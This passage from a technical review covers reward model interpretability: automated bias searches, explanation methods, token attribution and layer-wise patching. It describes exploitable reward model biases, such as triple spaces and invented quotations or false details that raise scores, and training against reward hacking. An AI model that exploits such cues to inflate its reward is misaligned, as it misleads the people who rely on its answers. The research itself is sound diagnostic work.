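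In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated the search for such cues. They define a bias as an attribute that raises the reward model's score on average but that a trusted judge dislikes. Their judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an attribute counts as disliked if the judge prefers the version with it in fewer than half of the comparisons.

The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as requests for Python help or for opinions on politicians. Six open language models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Wang and colleagues then reverse the scores and give them to another language model, along with several answers to the same prompt. This model suggests attributes that distinguish the answers. Because the scores are reversed, it treats the highest-scoring answers as the worst and looks for faults in them. They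 don't tell it that they are looking for biases, because it might then repeat known ones from its training data.

Grouping similar suggestions leaves up to 64 candidate attributes. GPT-5-mini adds each attribute to a sample of answers, changing as little else as possible, and the reward model and the judge evaluate the results. The search keeps the candidates that best combine a high reward with a low rating from the judge. A language model writes four variations of each remaining candidate, and the process repeats for five rounds. Wang and colleagues then test the final candidates on new prompts with three rewriting models from different companies, remove duplicates, and keep only the attributes that people would find undesirable.

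Most of the original answers lacked the attribute, so Wang and colleagues used them unchanged as the version without it. This means only one version was rewritten, which introduces the bias that RATE's second rewrite is meant to remove. Making minimal edits and using several rewriting models should keep that bias small.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the search overlooks biases by planting some. They used three attributes that a simple text search can detect: openings such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. When an answer had the planted attribute, they added a fixed amount to its reward and subtracted the same amount from a second copy of the reward, which stood in for the judge. They also added random noise to represent everything else that affects a score. The suggestion step often produced the planted attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bias,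 but it did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the attribute. Each condition had only ten trials, and the test covered only the first step of the search.

Wang and colleagues ran the full search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama-8B. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the candidates were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

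The reward model often gives a response a higher score when it has three spaces between words. No sampled answer to the political questions had this spacing, so the first step could not have suggested it. One answer contained a typo, which led the search to "minor spelling or typographical errors", then to repeated words, extra spacing and finally triple spaces. The reward model penalized the spelling errors by 0.40 points and the repeated words by 0.76, so a search without variations would have stopped there. Triple spaces raised the score by 0.41 points in the small sample from that round, which in a Bradley-Terry model corresponds to odds of about 1.5 to 1 in favor of the spaced version. The judge preferred that version 3% of the time. The effect appeared in most, but not all, of the topics where users wanted ordinary prose.

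More worryingly, the search also found that the reward model favors made-up quotations from named officials when a question is about a plausible but invented event. In one example, the original answer says that it can't provide information about a newspaper's corrections, and the rewrite adds a denial from an editor called Jane Doe. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias, so they tested the effect of adding specific, subtly false details about the event. They told the rewriting models not to change the answer's length or whether it refused the request. The false details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, or odds of about 12 to 1 in their favor, while the judge preferred them in only 16% of comparisons. A reward model can't look up whether an official said something, so it may score a detailed falsehood as if it were a well-informed answer.

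Even for familiar cues, this reward model's preferences depended on the topic. Across a broad mix of prompts, it favored only bold text out of seven kinds of formatting. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favored lists, which may be reasonable for such guides.

The search certainly missed some biases. Repeated rounds of variation found more biases than a single round with the same total number of candidates, but Wang and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each version. They also tested only one family of reward models. *BiasScope* (2026) runs a similar search on language models that act as judges, and it can use the judges' written explanations of their mistaken verdicts, which aren't available from a reward model that returns only a number.

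### Explanations that must hold in both directions

*RewardExplainer* trains a language model to suggest why a reward model scored one response above another. The language model reads the prompt, the higher-scoring response and the lower-scoring one, and proposes short explanations, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it." To test each explanation, a rewriting model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation becomes a positive training example if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it, and a negative example otherwise.

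Requiring both results protects against some rewriting errors. If the rewriting model's style raises every score by a point and the behavior itself has no effect, the first test succeeds but the second fails. The rewriting model also quotes the passages that show the behavior before it edits, then concentrates its edits there. GPT-5-mini rated the removals 9.3 out of 10 with this step and 8.0 without it.

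The evaluation used 300 unseen pairs of responses, with three explanations for each pair. The table gives the share of explanations that passed both tests. It shows results for the best version of RewardExplainer for each reward model, and the last column shows results for the fixed-attribute method of Jiang and colleagues.

| Reward model | RewardExplainer | GPT-4o | Fixed attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
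| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 48.4% | 35.6% | 21.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 41.4% | 35.0% | 23.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 45.3% | 38.1% | 19.2% |

Training on the reward model's feedback clearly helped the explainer, which had passed both tests only 32.3% of the time on FsfairX before that training. More than half of the final explanations still failed at least one test, so fluent explanations of a reward model's preference deserve suspicion until someone has tested them. If every rewrite moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of the explanations would pass both tests, so the trained explainer did moderately better than chance.

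An explanation can also pass both tests for the wrong reason. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", one explanation was that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer directly before giving any context. The lower-scoring response wrongly suggested that cattle have wings. Adding the behavior by putting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, but this also stated the correct answer clearly for the first time. Removing the behavior from the better response by moving the correct answer to the end lowered its score by 1.3. This drop is better evidence for an effect of order, because the response still contained the correct answer.

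*RewardExplainer* derived six suspected biases from 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B: padding, polished vocabulary, repetition of the user's details, extra topics beyond the question, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. The model also tended to favor plain answers without unnecessary commentary, so the effect of extra words on its scores seems to vary with context.

As a further check, *RewardExplainer* added these kinds of biases to rejected responses and trained the reward models to keep ranking them lower. For RM-Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on the explanations. The targeted data had a much larger advantage on a second test, JudgeBiasBench, where it raised accuracy from 69.0%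 to 74.5% and ordinary data raised it to 70.1%. The Skywork model gained only about one point on either test.

### Deciding when a cue is spurious

The order of the options is the only cue here that is irrelevant by construction. Whether the others should matter depends on who sets the standard. For example, one of the 17 candidates from Wang and colleagues occurs in replies to people who want a conspiracy theory confirmed. The reply suggests seeing a mental health professional if the topic causes distress, in one case right after the sentence "I can't help with that." Some readers would find the suggestion patronizing and others would find it considerate. Claude was the judge in this search, but a developer with different aims could judge the suggestion differently.

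Another suspected bias is favoring precise statements of uncertainty. *RewardExplainer* illustrates it with a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" that nothing in the prompt supports, and the objection to that claim is fair. Well-founded numbers, however, would help the reader. Fein and colleagues measured a penalty for hedging and want reward models to give more credit for admitting doubt. Training a reward model to distrust all precise statements of uncertainty could make that penalty worse.

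Anyone correcting a bias also has to measure its direction in each reward model first. Subtracting points for length would make sense for DeBERTa, but would make AllenAI's model even more likely to prefer a short wrong solution to a long correct one.

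## Attributing one score to the tokens of a response

Rewriting measures the effect of an attribute the analyst chose in advance. An analyst may instead want to know which words in a particular response produced its surprising score. The reward model doesn't provide this information, because its head computes the score from only the last token's activation. Token attribution methods divide the score among the tokens.

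Much of the work on token attribution for reward models aims to improve reinforcement learning rather than to explain the reward model. The policy picks one token at a time but receives one score at the end, which makes it hard to tell which choices to reinforce. Developers therefore want a reward for each token, and they mostly judge an attribution method by how well the policy trains with it.

### Reading the head at earlier positions

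Nothing prevents an analyst from applying the head at every token. *RED* (2024) does this with an existing reward model and credits each token with the change since the previous position:

credit of token t = R(x, y₁…yₜ) − R(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

One forward pass gives all the values, because the activation at each position depends only on the text up to that point. The credits sum to R(x, y) − R(x), the score of the full response minus the head's output for the prompt alone, because the intermediate scores cancel.

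The weakness of this method is that ordinary training ignores the intermediate outputs, so the head's output halfway through a sentence may not be a sensible score. If the output jumps from 1 to 3 at the word "because", the word may have improved the response, or the jump may be an artifact of applying the head to a token it wasn't trained to score.

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) uses these outputs in training. It splits each response into sentences, takes the change in output across each sentence as that sentence's reward, and combines the rewards into a response score for the Bradley-Terry loss. If all sentences had equal weight, the intermediate outputs would cancel and the loss would again depend only on the final one, so the method learns unequal weights. This produces a new reward model, whose sentence rewards don't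 explain the scores of an ordinary one. The same applies to the token-level reward model in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which was trained on minimally edited responses.

### Replacements, gradients, Shapley values and attention

Other methods leave the head at the last position and change the input. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's credit as the drop in score when a null token, one with little meaning of its own, takes its place:

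Iᵢ = R(E) − R(E with eᵢ replaced by e₀)

Here E is the list of embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the network's input, and e₀ is the embedding of the null token. A response of N tokens requires N extra forward passes, which is too slow for training, so Wu and colleagues use an approximation:

Iᵢ ≈ (gradient of R with respect to eᵢ) · (eᵢ − e₀)

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as the embedding moves, and the dot product extends that rate over the distance to the null token. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all tokens. The estimate is exact only if the rate stays constant over that distance, which it usually doesn't in a deep network.

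*Integrated gradients*, a general method for neural networks, reduce this error by averaging the gradient along a path. The path starts at E₀, where every response token is null, and runs in a straight line to the actual response:

creditᵢ = (eᵢ − e₀) · average over t from 0 to 1 of [gradient of R with respect to eᵢ, at E₀ + t(E − E₀)]

These credits sum to R(E) − R(E₀). In practice the analyst computes the gradient at m points on the path, which takes m forward and backward passes. Most of those points are blends of embeddings that don't correspond to any text.

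*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. The analyst starts with every token null and restores the tokens one at a time. A token's Shapley value is the change in score when it returns, averaged over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over orders of [R(tokens restored before i, plus i) − R(tokens restored before i)]

Shapley values also sum to R(E) − R(E₀). Calculating them exactly requires scoring every subset of the tokens, which means 2ᴺ scores, or more than a million for 20 tokens. To reduce this number, analysts can sample a limited number of orders in which to add the tokens, or treat groups of tokens as single units. Most of the subsets are texts full of gaps, unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

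The method that requires the least computation reuses attention weights that the network has already computed. In an attention layer, the last position receives a weighted average of vectors from all positions up to and including itself, with positive weights that sum to one. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) takes these weights from the reward model's last layer, averages them over the layer's attention heads and rescales them to sum to one over the response. A token with weight αᵢ receives the credit αᵢ × R(x, y).

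Attention weights don't reliably show which tokens produced the score. A position with a large weight contributes nothing if the vector it supplies doesn't move the final activation along w. The vectors in the last layer also contain information from earlier tokens, so a high weight on a full stop may reflect the sentence before it.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that every token's credit has the same sign as the response's score, even if the response has both good and bad parts. That sign is arbitrary because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point. Adding 5 to every score wouldn't change which responses the model prefers, but it would raise a score of −2 to 3 and turn the credit of every token in that response from negative to positive. Methods that subtract one score from another for the same prompt don't have this problem.

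### An example with two interacting words

Suppose a user asks about mixing bleach with ammonia, and the response is "It is not safe." The analyst leaves "It is" unchanged and replaces the other two words with null tokens, separately and together:

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| It is not safe | 4 |
| It is not (null) | 1 |
| It is (null) safe | −3 |
| It is (null) (null) | 0 |

Replacing "not" lowers the score by 7, and replacing "safe" lowers it by 3. The two credits sum to 10, although the two words together raise the score only from 0 to 4. Each replacement breaks up the phrase "not safe", so both credits include the value of the combination, which is 4 − 1 − (−3) + 0 = 6.

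Shapley values count it once. The word "not" adds 1 when it returns first and 7 when it returns after "safe", for an average of 4. The word "safe" adds −3 when it returns first and 3 when it returns after "not", for an average of 0. The two averages sum to the score.

The gradient methods also need scores for points between the null token and the word. Let a run from 0 (the null token) to 1 (the word "not"), and let b do the same for "safe". Suppose the score is a − 3b + 6ab, which matches all four rows of the table. At a = b = 1, the gradient is 1 + 6b = 7 for "not" and −3 + 6a = 3 for "safe", which match the single replacements. Along the path a = b = t, the gradients are 1 + 6t and −3 + 6t, and their averages, 4 and 0, match the Shapley values. These matches are exact because the formula is so simple. On a real network, the four methods would give four different sets of numbers.

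| Method | "not" | "safe" | Sum | Cost for N tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single replacement | 7 | 3 | 10 | N + 1 forward passes |
| Gradient | 7 | 3 | 10 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 0 | 4 | m forward and m backward passes |
| Shapley values | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2ᴺ forward passes, fewer with sampling |
| Head at each position | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 forward pass |
| Attention, with weights 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4 | 1 forward pass |

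In the fifth row, we assume that the head's output after "It is not" equals the score with "safe" replaced. Reading the head early is then like a Shapley calculation that adds the tokens in only one order, from left to right.

Credits can have the correct sum without being informative. The attention credits sum to 4 whatever the weights are. A reader could take the Shapley value of 0 for "safe" to mean that the word has no influence, but it lowers the score by 3 on its own and raises it by 3 after "not". An analyst who wants to know how removing "not" would change the score needs the credit of 7, which comes from the method whose credits don't sum to 4.

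### When redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged

A developer who replaces one final reward with many token rewards risks training the policy toward a different goal. This can't happen, at least in theory, if the token rewards for every response satisfy

sum of token rewards = R(x, y) + f(x)

where f(x) depends only on the prompt. The sum is then equivalent to the original score in the sense of *Direct Preference Optimization*, so the best policy stays the same, as long as future rewards count as much as immediate ones. The credits in *RED* satisfy the condition with f(x) = −R(x). Chan and colleagues derive a similar guarantee for their attention credits from potential-based shaping, an older result about extra rewards that cancel over the course of an episode, and in their experiments they keep the total reward for each response constant.

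The condition restricts only the sum of the token rewards. A developer could split the reward evenly, split it at random or give all of it to the first token, and the best policy would stay the same. The guarantee therefore can't show that an allocation is *faithful*, meaning that it correctly describes which tokens produced the reward model's score. It also doesn't cover which policy a limited amount of training will reach, which does depend on the allocation.

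Chan and colleagues compared three allocations and recorded the average reward during training, which uses a different scale for each task:

| Task | All at the end | Split evenly | Split by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, the even split produced 86% of the improvement that attention did, although it contains no information about which tokens mattered, so most of the benefit came from giving the policy more frequent rewards. On film reviews, the even split did worse than a single final reward, so the attention weights must have helped. They might have favored sentiment words without measuring how much each word contributed to the score.

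### Two recent allocation methods

The method of Wu and colleagues, called Process-to-Token, starts from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately. It uses the gradient estimate to find the influence of each token on its step's score, then sets

token reward = Rₛ + η × wᵢ × Rₛ, with wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / (sum of |Iⱼ| over the step)

where Rₛ is the step's score and η is 0.5. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its accuracy over seven math benchmarks. Training on the correctness of the final answer alone gave 48.0%. Adding the step's score to every token in the step raised this to 50.6%, and weighting the tokens by influence raised it to 53.8%.

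The guarantee about the best policy doesn't cover this method, because the rewards in a step of n tokens sum to (n + η) × Rₛ. The formula also ignores whether a token raised or lowered the score, so a token that lowered the score of a good step still receives a bonus, possibly a large one. Wu and colleagues tried a version that rewards tokens for raising the score and penalizes them for lowering it, and the policy's accuracy fell to 52.6%. They suggest that the positive and negative terms were out of balance.

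Accuracy also varied with the null token. It was 53.8% with the padding token, 52.5% with the average of all embeddings, 51.4% with a vector of zeros and 50.3% with the marker that ends a turn. Wu and colleagues point out that this marker signals a finished response, so inserting it adds information instead of removing it. The credits therefore depend on the replacement, but these differences don't show which replacement best describes the reward model.

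Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that assigning credit more finely isn't always better, because people judge whole responses and dividing one noisy judgement among hundreds of tokens can amplify the noise. Their method first divides the score among sentences. It replaces each sentence with several variants, measures how the score and the sentence's embedding change, and fits a vector that predicts one change from the other. A bargaining formula then turns these vectors into positive shares. The formula is designed to keep important sentences from receiving too little, so the shares reflect a kind of fairness and not just influence.

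Within each sentence, a small network assigns every token a positive number αₜ, and the token's share is αₜ divided by the sum for the sentence. The network learns alongside the policy during reinforcement learning, while the reward model stays fixed. It therefore learns shares that help the policy improve, and nothing in this training requires them to match each token's effect on the score. In theory the token rewards sum to the original score, but in practice Chen and colleagues use the shares to adjust the policy's updates and limit their size for stability.

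With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the resulting policy won about 52% of comparisons against a policy trained on attention credits and lost 38%. Against SCAR, a method that uses Shapley values, it won about 48% and lost 43%. Shapley values are better justified in theory as a description of the reward model, so this result also suggests that usefulness and faithfulness are separate goals.

### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

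An analyst could test an attribution method directly by replacing the tokens with the highest credits and checking whether the score drops more than when the same number of random tokens are replaced. If the credits are gradient estimates, the analyst could compare them with the exact score changes that result from replacing the tokens. The analyst could also train a reward model to respond to a known word and check whether the method finds that word.

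Chan and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues instead judge their methods mainly by the policies they produce. Wu and colleagues call their credits high-fidelity, but they don't compare the gradient estimate with exact replacement. These results don't show how well any of the credits describe a reward model. Attributions of the score to layers have failed to match the results of interventions, and attributions to tokens may also fail. Until someone tests token credits this way, a heat map of them is best treated as a source of hypotheses to check by rewriting the response.

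### Scoring every one-word response

When a response is a single token, the whole score belongs to that token in the context of the prompt, so no attribution is needed. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a one-token response. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

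Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "freedom". The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code, but also to "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of safety datasets, though they did not test this.

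Christian and colleagues also found that the reward models tend to overvalue common words. Word frequency and score had a significant positive association in all ten models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing ever, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so they controlled for sentiment. The association remained in eight models for "worst", but only five for "greatest" and two for "best". This is only an association, and common words may make better one-word answers than obscure ones.

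A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced the split between "love" and "freedom" to the underlying language models. Using 54 prompts and a standard psychological word list, it confirmed that Llama-based reward models rank words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones do, and words about relationships lower. On prompts about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The same differences appeared in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma language models, before and after instruction tuning.

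To rule out differences in preference data, they trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The gap remained large in two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its biases.

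Exhaustive scoring avoids having to divide credit, but it can't detect interactions between tokens, such as "not" and "safe". One-word answers are also unlike most of the responses that reward models score in practice. The 2025 study found similar patterns when it searched for high- and low-scoring responses of several tokens, but a model that scores "freedom" above "love" as a one-word answer won't necessarily do the same when the words appear in a page of career advice.

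## Tracing a score through the layers of the network

An analyst can divide a score among the parts of the network as well as among the words of the response. This is unusually easy to start with a reward model because the head is linear and every layer adds its output to the same running vector. Nadaf built the reward-lens library on this structure and tried it on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, which both have 32 layers. The preference pairs came from RewardBench, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

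### The score as a sum of sublayers

At the last token, the residual stream ends as

s = e + a₀ + m₀ + a₁ + m₁ + … + a₃₁ + m₃₁

where e is the embedding of the last token, and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers in layer l. The dot product of w with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so

w · s = w · e + (w · a₀ + w · m₀) + … + (w · a₃₁ + w · m₃₁)

This gives 65 terms, one for the embedding and one for each of the 64 sublayers. Subtracting the rejected response's terms from the chosen response's splits the difference between their scores in the same way. If both responses end with the same marker, the embedding term cancels.

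The complication is that the head reads s only after a final normalisation. Llama models divide s by its root-mean-square size, ρ, and multiply each entry by a learned gain. The gains can be folded into w, which gives a new vector w′, and the score becomes

r = (w′ · e + w′ · a₀ + w′ · m₀ + … + w′ · m₃₁) / ρ + b

This is still exact, but ρ depends on all the sublayers, so removing one rescales the terms of all the others. Suppose the stream has two entries, s = (6, 8), with w′ = (1, 0) and b = 0. Then ρ is 7.07 and the score is 0.85. If one sublayer contributed (0, 8), its term is zero because that vector is at right angles to w′, but removing the sublayer lowers ρ to 4.24 and raises the score to 1.41.

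Nadaf leaves the normalisation out of the terms and includes it only in the model's actual score. The terms therefore don't generally add up to that score, although Nadaf lists a matching sum as a correctness check. The omission can matter. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that when an analyst removes an attention head from an ordinary language model, the change in the final normalisation alone can offset about 30% of the head's direct effect on average.

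### Reading the score at each layer

Summing the terms up to layer l gives the score the head would return if later layers added nothing (again ignoring the normalisation). Nadaf calls this the reward lens, after the logit lens, which applies a language model's unembedding matrix to its intermediate layers. For each pair, Nadaf tracked the gap between the two responses' scores and recorded the first layer at which it reached half its final size, as a fraction of the network's depth. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of this fraction over pairs, with ArmoRM's average final gap in the last column.

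| Type of pair | Skywork, depth | ArmoRM, depth | ArmoRM, final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |

In Skywork, the gap typically reaches half its final size only around the 29th of the 32 layers. Nadaf takes this as a sign of a single mechanism near the output, and attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its 19 objectives. But ArmoRM's depths also follow the size of the final gap exactly. When the final gap is small, a chance fluctuation in an early layer can reach half of it. The ArmoRM lens also averages the 19 objectives' weight vectors, but the model weights the objectives differently for each prompt, so the lens doesn't track the model's score.

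A preference can form before a lens can read it, because later layers can turn a difference that lies along another direction toward w. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) found such a delay in generative judges. Mukherjee and Sitaram took the residual stream from a run with the two answers in the opposite order and patched it into the original run at the position where the judge gives its verdict. In the median judge, the patch first flipped the verdict at 58% of the network's depth, while a lens could not read the verdict until 91%. The patch worked at an earlier layer than the lens in 34 of 39 judges. These depths are approximate, since the study tested ten depths on 8 to 12 items per judge.

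### Attributing the gap to single sublayers

Component attribution uses the same terms one at a time. Nadaf ranked them by absolute size for each pair and counted how often each sublayer was in the top ten. In both models, the last MLP was in the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category tested, compared with about 31 expected from a random ranking. In Skywork, two other late MLPs in each category appeared almost as often. On one helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed 5.60 points to the gap, and the two before it contributed 1.90 and 0.91.

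The ten sublayers that contributed most to Skywork's score were also nearly the same for every type of pair. The overlap between two types (the number of sublayers on both lists divided by the number on either) ranged from 0.82 to 1.00, compared with 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM. Because attribution doesn't change anything in the network, it can't establish on its own that a few late MLPs determine Skywork's score whatever the subject.

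### Swapping activations between two responses

Activation patching does change something. Nadaf copied each sublayer's output from the rejected response's run into the chosen response's, which gives a component c the effect

effect of c = r(chosen) − r(chosen, with c's output from the rejected run)

Dividing the effect by the original gap gives a score where 1 means that the swap removes the whole preference. Patching requires a separate forward pass for each component. Nadaf reports that patching all 64 sublayers for one pair takes about 30 minutes, compared with 10 seconds for attribution, and ran the patching test on only one pair of each type. The table gives the rank correlation between the sizes of the attribution and the patching effect across the 64 sublayers.

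| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Four of these six values are negative, including all three that are statistically significant. All six would be close to 1 if attribution identified the sublayers that matter. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.3 points), the second MLP (11.5) and the first attention sublayer (6.1). The late MLPs with the highest attributions had patching effects near zero. On the correctness pair, attention sublayers in the middle of the network had the largest effects, between 13 and 16 points.

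### How the two measures can disagree

Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy. A small network with three components and no normalisation illustrates this. The early component E outputs 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, in a direction at right angles to w. The late component L multiplies E's output by 4 and adds the result along w. The backup component B comes last and adds whatever is missing, 4E − L. A correct response then scores 4 and a wrong one scores 0.

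| Component | Output, correct response | Output, wrong response | Attribution | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (early) | 1, at right angles to w | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| L (late) | 4, along w | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B (backup) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the analyst replaces L's output with 0, B receives E = 1 and L = 0 and adds 4, so the score doesn't change. When the analyst replaces E's output with 0, both L and B output 0 and the score falls to 0. Attribution therefore gives L all of the credit and E none, while patching gives E all of it and L none. Both results are correct, because L supplies the 4 points in the normal run but the preference would remain without it.

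Language models contain components that offset each other. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed layers from a language model and found that later layers partly compensated. Removing early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect on the output, while removing very late layers had only direct effects. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes the idea that backup components start compensating after others are removed, and argues that the opposing components already counteract each other in the intact model. Suppose L adds 8 along w and B always subtracts half of L's output. The score is again 4, and replacing L's output with 0 lowers it by only 4, half of L's attribution, even though B still follows the same rule.

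### Weaknesses of the patching test

Redundancy can't explain the near-zero effect of the last MLP, because only the normalisation comes after it. The last MLP corresponds to B in the small network, and B's attribution and patching effect must agree. Replacing the last MLP's output at the last token should therefore change the score by that MLP's attribution, apart from the rescaling. For Skywork's helpfulness pair, that attribution was 5.60 points.

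A more likely explanation is how the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter text. If the rejected response is shorter, the last token of the chosen response keeps its own activation. The last MLP's outputs at other positions never reach the head, so the MLP's measured effect is exactly zero, whatever it contributes. If the rejected response is longer, the last token receives an activation from partway through the rejected response. Nadaf does not report the lengths of the tested pairs.

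Copying activations by position also affects the early layers. Once two responses diverge, the tenth token of one is unrelated to the tenth token of the other, so swapping the first MLP's output combines information about one word with the embedding of a different word. This swap lowered the score by 30.3 points, almost five times Skywork's average gap of 6.4 on helpfulness pairs. A swap that cleanly replaced the chosen response's information with the rejected response's should move the score toward that of the rejected response, not far beyond it. The large effect suggests that the patched activations were unlike those of any real text, and that this mismatch caused part of the drop.

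Both problems lower the correlation, because one shrinks the effects of late sublayers and the other inflates the effects of early ones. The negative values may come partly from the method. They are also uncertain because they come from a single-author preprint that tested only one pair per type. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, the rank correlation was 0.125, but a few extreme sublayers raised the ordinary correlation to 0.42.

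The library includes a check for unnatural activations, which Nadaf did not apply to these results. It measures the Mahalanobis distance between a patched activation and the average of normal ones, which accounts for how much normal activations vary in each direction, and flags any distance above 2. That threshold suits a single number but is too low for a long vector. Normally distributed vectors with 4,096 entries typically lie at a distance of about 64 from their average, so the check would flag nearly every natural activation too.

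A better test would use pairs of equal length that differ in one token. Nadaf's documentation includes a suitable pair, in which "2+2 equals 4." is preferred to "2+2 equals 5." Positions would then match, and each sublayer's effect would reflect only correctness. *Alignment is Localized* (2025), a study of policies, avoids mismatched positions in another way. It runs a base model and its tuned version on the same text and copies a layer's activations from one to the other, so the tokens are the same at every position.

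### Larger intervention studies

Nobody seems to have repeated Nadaf's patching experiment directly. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran the closest large study, which compared attribution with *knockouts*. In a knockout, the analyst removes a component instead of swapping in its output from another response. This doesn't require two texts to line up, though it can also produce unnatural activations.

Across 41 generative judges, the correlation between attribution and the effect of a knockout was 0.31, and it was below 0.5 for 95% of the judges. Attribution peaked at layer 30, while knockout effects peaked at layer 18. Mukherjee and Sitaram traced 82% of the effect they studied to indirect paths, in which a component changes the verdict by changing what later components do. Attribution measures only the direct path, so it misses E's effect in the small network above, which is entirely indirect.

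The study also tested five scalar reward models and found a correlation of 0.32. An earlier analysis based on stored activations had given about 0.97 for reward models, but a check with random components showed that this figure was an artifact. The study gives little further detail about the five models, so it doesn't show how much the correlation varies between them.

In both studies, attribution was a poor guide to which components matter. The relationship was negative in the smaller study and weakly positive in the larger one, whose result deserves more weight. Nadaf's advice to use attribution for exploration and confirm any causal claim with an intervention holds either way.

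Other studies of generative judges suggest that different components read the input and evaluate it, which would produce such a mismatch. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found early MLPs that encode the input and late components that evaluate it across different tasks. *Beyond Scores* (2026) altered the input to models that judge summaries, then removed their attention heads one at a time. Removing some heads moved the rating back toward the original summary's rating, while removing others moved it further away. Reward models start from the same kind of language model and may share this structure, but their scalar head replaces the part of the network that produces a written verdict.

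### Concept directions

Nadaf also looked for the directions of six concepts in the activations. For each concept, the library calculates a direction v as the difference of means between contrasting texts. It then measures the cosine between v and w, adds v to the last token's activation in amounts from −2 to 2, and records how much the score changes per unit. These are the results for Skywork:

| Concept | Cosine with w | Change in score per unit | Change divided by cosine |
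|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so all six concepts are far more aligned with w than random directions would be. The score also rose almost perfectly linearly as Nadaf added more of the agreement direction. Nadaf considers this strong evidence that the model represents agreement as a linear direction.

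The straight line is much weaker evidence than it looks. By default, the library works at the final layer, where only the normalisation and the linear head remain. Adding an amount α of v there changes w · s by

α × (length of w) × (cosine between v and w)

which is a straight line for any direction at all, whether or not it represents a concept. The slope only restates the cosine, and the nearly constant last column of the table is what this formula predicts. Adding the direction at an earlier layer would be more informative, because the rest of the network would then have to process it. In ArmoRM, where no cosine exceeds 0.08 in size, the same ratio varies between about 0.05 and 0.10, probably because the averaged weight vector is not the one that produces the score.

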